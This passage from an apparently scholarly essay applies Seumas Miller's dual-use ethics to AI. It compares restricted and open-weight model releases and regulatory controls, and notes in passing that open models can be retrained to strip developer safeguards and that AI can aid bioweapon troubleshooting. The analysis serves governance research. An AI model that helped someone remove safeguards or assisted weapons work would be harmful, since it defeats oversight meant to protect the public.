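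Evans objects that research leads to benefits or harms through what people and institutions do with it, and how well they do it, rather than by chance. He accepts that someone with enough information could in principle assign a probability to every step and calculate an expected value. In practice, though, there are too many steps, and people tend to overrate benefits that are close to them, as scientists may overrate the satisfaction of doing the research.

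He therefore adds two kinds of consideration. One is relational, and applies when a use of research depends on many people acting together. Defenders of the experiments on H5N1 bird flu said the results would help to produce vaccines. This would require other scientists to build on the work, companies to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, regulators to check it, doctors and pharmacists to give it to patients, and health authorities to persuade people to accept it. If any essential step fails, the research may not improve health. Evans doubts that manufacturers could make enough vaccine in a pandemic, or that it would reach the developing countries where pandemic strains are most likely to arise.

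Security also has a positional side, meaning that its value to one party depends on another lacking something. People are safe from a biological attack only if would-be attackers lack the means. Terrorists do not usually cooperate with the scientists whose work they exploit, and Evans calls them "parasitic" on it, so the aim is to cut the connection between the two. Some measures work in both ways. A laboratory's code of conduct, for example, helps its members do good science together and makes a malicious colleague easier to notice.

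Evans uses Miller's work as well as criticising it. He cites the 2013 chapter for the idea that scientists act collectively when they build on one another's results, and he extends that idea from the laboratory to the clinic. The extension does not fit easily with Miller's theory, which requires each participant to have the shared end. A virologist who wants only to publish, or a pharmacist who wants only to be paid, may not have public health as an end. Evans counts people as participants insofar as they intend vaccination to happen, even if their other intentions differ.

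Miller and Selgelid had already qualified the formula. They warn that probability judgements about dual-use research are unreliable, and doubt that anyone could have predicted a vaccine-resistant smallpox from work on a contraceptive for mice. They point out that the risks change because scientists, terrorists and security officials all react to one another. They also recommend looking for ways around a dilemma, such as publishing a result without the details needed to repeat the experiment, before weighing its two sides. They call this "designing-in ethics", a phrase Evans takes up.

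Those qualifications mostly concern the risk of harm. Evans's point about benefits still stands, because Miller and Selgelid do not trace how a finding becomes a treatment that reaches patients. Evans shows that the case for the H5N1 work may fail even when the science is sound, if nobody can make or deliver enough doses. He describes his proposal as a supplement to existing ways of making decisions and gives no method for combining these factors to judge a particular experiment.

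Evans also thinks that professional codes, export controls and secrecy classifications are unlikely to work on amateurs, who belong to no profession and need little specialist skill. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and systems, was becoming open to students and hobbyists. He points to three people whom US authorities arrested in the first half of 2014 for making the poison ricin from castor beans. One case involved a student who allegedly meant no harm, and the other two involved plans to kill particular people. Nobody was hurt. Evans expects similar incidents with biotechnology, and recommends teaching biosafety in schools, improving forensics and disease surveillance, and equipping hospitals to contain infections.

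This objection applies to three of Miller's five regulatory measures, since licensed laboratories, compulsory training and staff vetting all work best on people who have an employer. It applies less to his proposal with Selgelid to license DNA synthesisers and check anyone who buys or uses them. Those checks could reach a hobbyist buying a machine, but they would not have stopped anyone from obtaining castor beans.

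Selgelid later joined Evans and colleagues in arguing that governments may sometimes justifiably censor research whose publication could be catastrophic. But they note that authoritarian governments routinely defend censorship by citing the dangers of what they suppress. They want officials who restrict publication to face oversight and to follow principles drawn from the theory of free speech, rather than only weigh costs and benefits. This develops a worry that Miller and Selgelid expressed in 2007 when they rejected full governmental control.

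### Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos on what a paper leaves out

While Evans follows research forward to its uses, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), three social scientists at King's College London, ask whether research is as easy to misuse as the dual-use debate supposes. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes the opening of the 2007 article as typical of how people present the problem. In their view, the opening implies that someone could readily turn a "piece" of well-meant research to bad ends, and it takes little account of the difficulties.

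They name three bodies of knowledge that this picture leaves out. The first concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and working alongside others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Someone who reads a paper on modifying a virus may still be unable to do it. The second concerns organisation. Studies of weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq found that each stage, from research through production to testing, needed different experts who cooperated, and that organisational problems held the programmes back. The third concerns context. The same knowledge may serve defence or attack, and often only the wider circumstances show which.

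Marris and colleagues base their argument on years of attending scientific and policy meetings, and on a review of the literature since 1999. The term "tacit knowledge" did not appear in any of the six influential reports they list. They also compare two articles by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker. His 2006 article, which does not mention the concept, had 96 citations, while his 2011 article, which discusses it in depth, had five. The earlier article had five more years to collect citations, so the comparison is only suggestive. Marris and colleagues conclude that fears about synthetic biology are exaggerated and, more importantly, misplaced, and that the resulting policies are unlikely to do much good.

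This reading of Miller and Selgelid is partly unfair. Marris and colleagues infer from the quoted passage, which mentions "malevolent non-researchers", that the danger comes from outsiders and that the dilemma belongs to the researcher. But in the next sentence of the abstract, Miller and Selgelid call it a dilemma for governments too, and early in the article they add that other researchers, or their governments, might misuse the results. One of their examples is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a nuclear company in the Netherlands before largely establishing Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. They also discuss context at some length. Because intentions are hard to verify, they suggest looking at the quantity of a weaponised pathogen to tell protective research from preparation for an attack, and admit that even this may not be conclusive.

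The article also acknowledges practical obstacles. It says that terrorists would endanger themselves by handling pathogens, and that most researchers and laboratory workers lacked the know-how for synthetic genomics, the construction of genetic material from scratch. It adds that anyone hoping to apply the mousepox technique to smallpox would first have to obtain the smallpox virus.

Yet Miller and Selgelid present the lack of know-how as a current shortage that technology may soon ease. They expect that a terrorist could before long buy a bench-top DNA synthesiser and use it to assemble a deadly virus from readily available materials. They describe the mousepox technique as relatively straightforward because standard textbooks explain it and it needs no extraordinary equipment. Marris and colleagues rightly reject this kind of inference, since a textbook method may still require practice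 and a team.

This point affects how the no means to harm principle applies more than whether the principle is right. If a published method is useless without years of laboratory experience, it may not be a means to great harm, so there is less reason to censor it. The greater danger is then teaching the practical skills to the wrong person. That would strengthen the case for two measures on Miller's list, training and personnel checks, including the checks on students that he and Selgelid were reluctant to support.

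## Can his approach work for AI and other widely available technology?

Miller's regulatory measures work best when somebody controls the dangerous thing. A laboratory holds the pathogen, a university employs the researcher, and a journal decides whether to publish the method. Software is harder to control because anyone with a copy can easily make another. The same is true of an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

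### Which software Miller counts as dual-use

Miller and Bossomaier discuss this in their 2024 book, partly reworking material from Miller's 2018 book. They consider software dual-use if it can become an integral part of a weapon, or can otherwise cause serious harm on a large scale fairly directly. They explain the idea with two imaginary attacks. In one, a terrorist hacks into a truck's computer and steers the truck into a crowd. The internet makes this possible, but the truck is the weapon and a person controls it. In the other, the terrorist writes a worm that finds trucks connected to the internet and drives them into crowds. Here the software selects and controls the trucks, so they treat it as integral to the weapon.

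They reach the following verdicts on particular technologies.

| Technology | Dual-use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer viruses | Yes | They can be weapons, as Stuxnet was when it attacked Iranian nuclear facilities |
| Autonomous robots | Yes | They can carry weapons, including weapons of mass destruction |
| The internet | No | It is infrastructure that an attacker may use or damage |
| Social media and big data | No | They spread or store information, and people then do the harm |
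| Encryption and blockchain | Probably not | The harm is too indirect |
| Facial recognition | One device, no; a society-wide system, perhaps | Constant tracking of a population could itself be a grave violation of rights |

Miller and Bossomaier's reasoning about encryption shows how strict the dual-use test is. Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom. A nurse who cannot see the correct dose gives the wrong one, and the patient dies. Miller and Bossomaier blame the criminals for the death, not the nurse. But because the nurse's act comes between the encryption and the death, they doubt that encryption is dual-use. They admit that they are somewhat vague about how far removed the harm may be from the use of the technology. The classification matters in practice because they want stricter regulation of technologies that people can turn into weapons.

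Language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code, are not on their list. Their guidelines on machine learning concern policing and the courts, where they warn about biased data and argue that presence at a predicted crime hotspot does not justify a search. Their test gives different answers for a language model depending on what it is doing. A model that tells a terrorist how to make a bomb resembles the social media sites on which terrorists share manuals, and they exclude those sites. A model that breaks into machines and controls them for an attacker resembles the worm. They also include the tools that security testers use to find flaws in software, because attackers can use them too. A model that is good at finding flaws seems to belong with these tools.

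Excluding mere information is hard to reconcile with Miller's work on biology. The mousepox paper was information too, and several people might have had to act before it harmed anyone. If encryption doesn't count as dual-use because a nurse would have to act before it did harm, the paper shouldn't count either, because a would-be terrorist with a laboratory would have to act. Miller could answer that the paper helps people make a weapon and encryption does not. But then an AI model that gives the same help should also count as dual-use.

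### How writers on AI use the biosecurity model

The idea of applying lessons from biosecurity to AI is older than today's language models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested studying how people had governed chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology, and which norms from those fields would suit AI.

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose that research on powerful language models should count as dual-use research of concern. They adapt the US biosecurity advisory board's seven categories to AI. For example, they replace experiments that defeat a vaccine with language models outpacing fact-checking and watermarks. Some of the parallels are loose. One biological category covers changes to the range of species that a pathogen can infect, but their AI version concerns attackers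 rather than victims, since it covers cheap models widening the range of people who can misuse them.

They cite Selgelid, Resnik and Evans but not Miller, although they devote a section to shared responsibility. They want to spread responsibility along a chain that runs from the programmers and the people who choose the training data to the companies that build on a model and its final users. This would relieve the manufacturer of some of the burden. They compare a developer's limited responsibility to a parent's responsibility for a child. On Miller's account, however, several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, so adding users to the chain does not automatically reduce the responsibility of the developer's staff.

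Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, reads Miller and Selgelid's 2008 book as making estimates of likelihood and value essential to every analysis of dual use, and objects that nobody can make such estimates for technologies like language models. The objection is fair against anyone who relies on these estimates, but, as with Evans's similar criticism, Miller and Selgelid had already qualified the method.

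Hähnel also offers a distinction that Miller could use. A technique for modifying microbes carries a first-order risk, because someone could use it directly to make a dangerous organism. A language model also carries a higher-order risk, because someone could use it to develop other dangerous technologies, which nobody can list in advance. Miller could then treat a language model as dual-use without calling it a weapon. Hähnel speaks of the collective responsibility of universities, companies and states, whereas Miller assigns that responsibility to the people in them. But Hähnel shares Miller's worry that if a whole community takes on the risk, it may become impossible to hold any individual responsible.

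In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that precautions should begin early in the research because AI is difficult to govern. The proposed measures include checklists, pre-registration of studies and review by ethics committees like those in medicine. These measures have much in common with the training and local committees that Miller and Selgelid discussed.

Researchers who are aware of a risk do not always act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of them the researchers recognised that their work was dual-use, but only 15% of the papers reported a concrete countermeasure. Of the 31 papers where researchers recognised the risk, 48% reported no countermeasure, not even general advice on defence. Researchers who recognised the risk did give general advice more often than those who did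 not. They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Some researchers may do nothing because they have no power to act. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls this the "dual-use agency gap". It is mainly about military and surveillance uses, and so about the older sense of dual use. It argues that AI researchers work increasingly far from where others deploy their results, and often cannot contest or refuse those uses.

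This is a serious problem for any ethics addressed to individual scientists, and Miller's theory solves it only in part. He holds that responsibility requires control, so a researcher with no influence would not be responsible. But people who have no influence alone may have some together. If most of a laboratory's engineers refused to work on a project, its managers would have to listen. Miller's theory therefore gives researchers a reason to organise, which fits the community-level measures that the ICLR paper recommends. It does not remove the obstacle he had already described, that each researcher may hold back only if the others do.

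### The objection from diffusion

The broadest criticism of Miller's approach is that it cannot work for technology that spreads. Hähnel argues that the more widely a technology has spread through a society, the harder it is to control. This is a problem for Miller's definition, his regulatory measures and his account of responsibility.

Miller's definition excludes trivial cases such as baseball bats, but a general-purpose AI model has both trivial and serious uses, since the same model can correct an essay or explain how to handle a pathogen. The dual-use category would take in a vast amount of harmless activity if it included every such model, and would miss the dangerous uses if it included none. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on language processing, defines dual use more broadly than Miller does, as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts, which could cover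 a single fraud. Many of the harms that Grinbaum and Adomaitis list, such as disinformation and toxic language, would probably fall outside Miller's category, because they consist in false beliefs or build up over many separate acts. The best way to keep his definition may be to apply it to particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, rather than to whole models.

Diffusion also makes mistakes permanent, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. This is not entirely new, since a journal could not recall the mousepox paper either. But people need less expertise to use a model than to use a paper, because a model can explain its output and answer questions. They can also retrain it to remove safeguards that the developer built in.

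The remaining difficulty is Miller's own limit on responsibility, which may excuse people for improbable and distant harms that involve many intervening agents. One company might train an open-weight model, another host it, a hobbyist modify it, a start-up build a product on it and a stranger misuse that product. Those at the start of the chain might then seem not to be responsible for the harm. This objection is an inference from Miller's text, and none of the writers above raises it.

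Miller has a good reply, because a long chain is only one of his three conditions. If a developer's tests show that a model could help with an attack as soon as it is released, the harm is neither distant nor clearly improbable, and the people who release the model remain responsible however many others handle it. His limit on responsibility is more likely to excuse the mathematicians who worked out the underlying techniques decades earlier. Good intentions don't excuse the developers either. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, criticizes ethical debate for concentrating on what researchers intended and neglecting what happens as others circulate and repurpose their work. This criticism doesn't apply to the no means to harm principle, because the principle concerns what people can foresee.

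Miller and Bossomaier's discussion of autonomous weapons supports the reply. They imagine a villain who sets trained dogs on a victim. He is responsible for the killing even though he can no longer intervene once the dogs are deep in the forest. People who release an open model also give up control, but they don't intend harm, so their fault would be taking too few precautions. The dogs are not moral agents, and according to Miller and Bossomaier, neither are existing computers, so a machine that carries out part of an attack does not count as an intervening agent in the way a person does. As AI takes over tasks from people, fewer people will stand between the developer and the harm, and Miller's limit will excuse developers less.

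### A restricted model and an open one

Two releases from the autumn of 2026 show which of Miller's measures still work once a technology is widely available. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (The Next Web, 2026). The comparison below concerns how the companies released their models, not how dangerous the models are.

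| Miller's measure | Fable and Mythos | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Anthropic can guard the weights | Mistral could guard them only until release |
| Licensing | A government could license the developer; Anthropic already approves users of Mythos | A government could license the developer or large hosts, but not every person with a copy |
| Training | Anthropic could require it of organisations that use Mythos | Employers and universities could require it of their own staff |
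| Personnel checks | Anthropic can vet applicants for Mythos and close the accounts of Fable users | Employers can vet staff, but nobody can vet everyone who downloads the model |
| Limits on dissemination | Anthropic can tighten the safeguards after release | Mistral had to decide before release what the model would contain |

Someone can still apply all five measures to the restricted model. For the open model, most of them depend on decisions made before release or on the user's employer. The difference is largest for a hobbyist working alone, the sort of person Evans thought professional codes would not reach. Anthropic can refuse such a person access to Mythos, but Mistral cannot take back a model that the person has already downloaded.

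Restricted access still falls short of the compulsory licensing that Miller and Selgelid recommended, because Anthropic chose its own restrictions and decides who qualifies. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that scientists misjudge risks and benefits because of their biases and limited knowledge, so they should share the assessment with others who are better able to make it. This is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's arrangement, and a company that profits from a release has a further source of bias. Competition also weakens any restriction that one company adopts alone, because a determined user can turn to a rival's open model if it is good enough for the purpose.

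The benefits of open release count against treating it as simply irresponsible. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that strict rules could stop researchers from reproducing one another's results and shut out less established teams. Miller's principle allows such benefits to outweigh the risk, but nobody can reverse an open release, so the case for it has to be strong before release.

### Who can still prevent misuse

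Defenders of Miller's approach can reply that some people and companies keep some control over a technology even when it is widely available. The developer still decides what to train and what to publish. A trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary home computer has, so most people who want to run one will have to rent machines. Companies that host models, and those that supply them with chips, can then check their customers. Someone planning a biological attack also needs physical materials. Miller and Selgelid wanted licences for DNA synthesisers and checks on their buyers, and firms that make DNA to order could check their customers too.

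These controls have gaps. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that developers increasingly know how to make capable models small and cheap, that most large developers do not depend on government funding, and that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another. Checks on DNA orders would not stop a cyberattack, which needs no biological material.

Another theoretical question is whether a chip supplier shares any responsibility in Miller's sense. Joint action requires a shared end, and a supplier's staff may want only to sell chips. Miller and Bossomaier answer that institutions can create moral responsibilities that nobody had before. If the law required suppliers to report suspicious customers, the staff who took on that job would acquire a duty and become part of the web of prevention. Until such a law exists, their responsibilities are less clear.

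The protection that the physical controls give depends partly on tacit knowledge, which Marris and colleagues argued publications leave out. AI weakens their argument somewhat. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that general-purpose AI can provide laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting for biological and chemical weapons development. A beginner normally learns troubleshooting from an experienced colleague, who, unlike a paper, can answer questions about why an experiment failed.

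A beginner using an AI model may describe the problem badly, or understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. Testing the model's answers therefore does not measure what people can do at the bench with its help. The organisational obstacles that Marris and colleagues found in state weapons programmes might also remain, since advice does not supply a team or a production site.

Manual skill would matter less if AI systems operated laboratory equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that connecting these systems to physical equipment creates serious security weaknesses, and calls for protecting the equipment as well as the data. Miller's rules on physical security would then have to cover remote access to a laboratory as well as physical entry.
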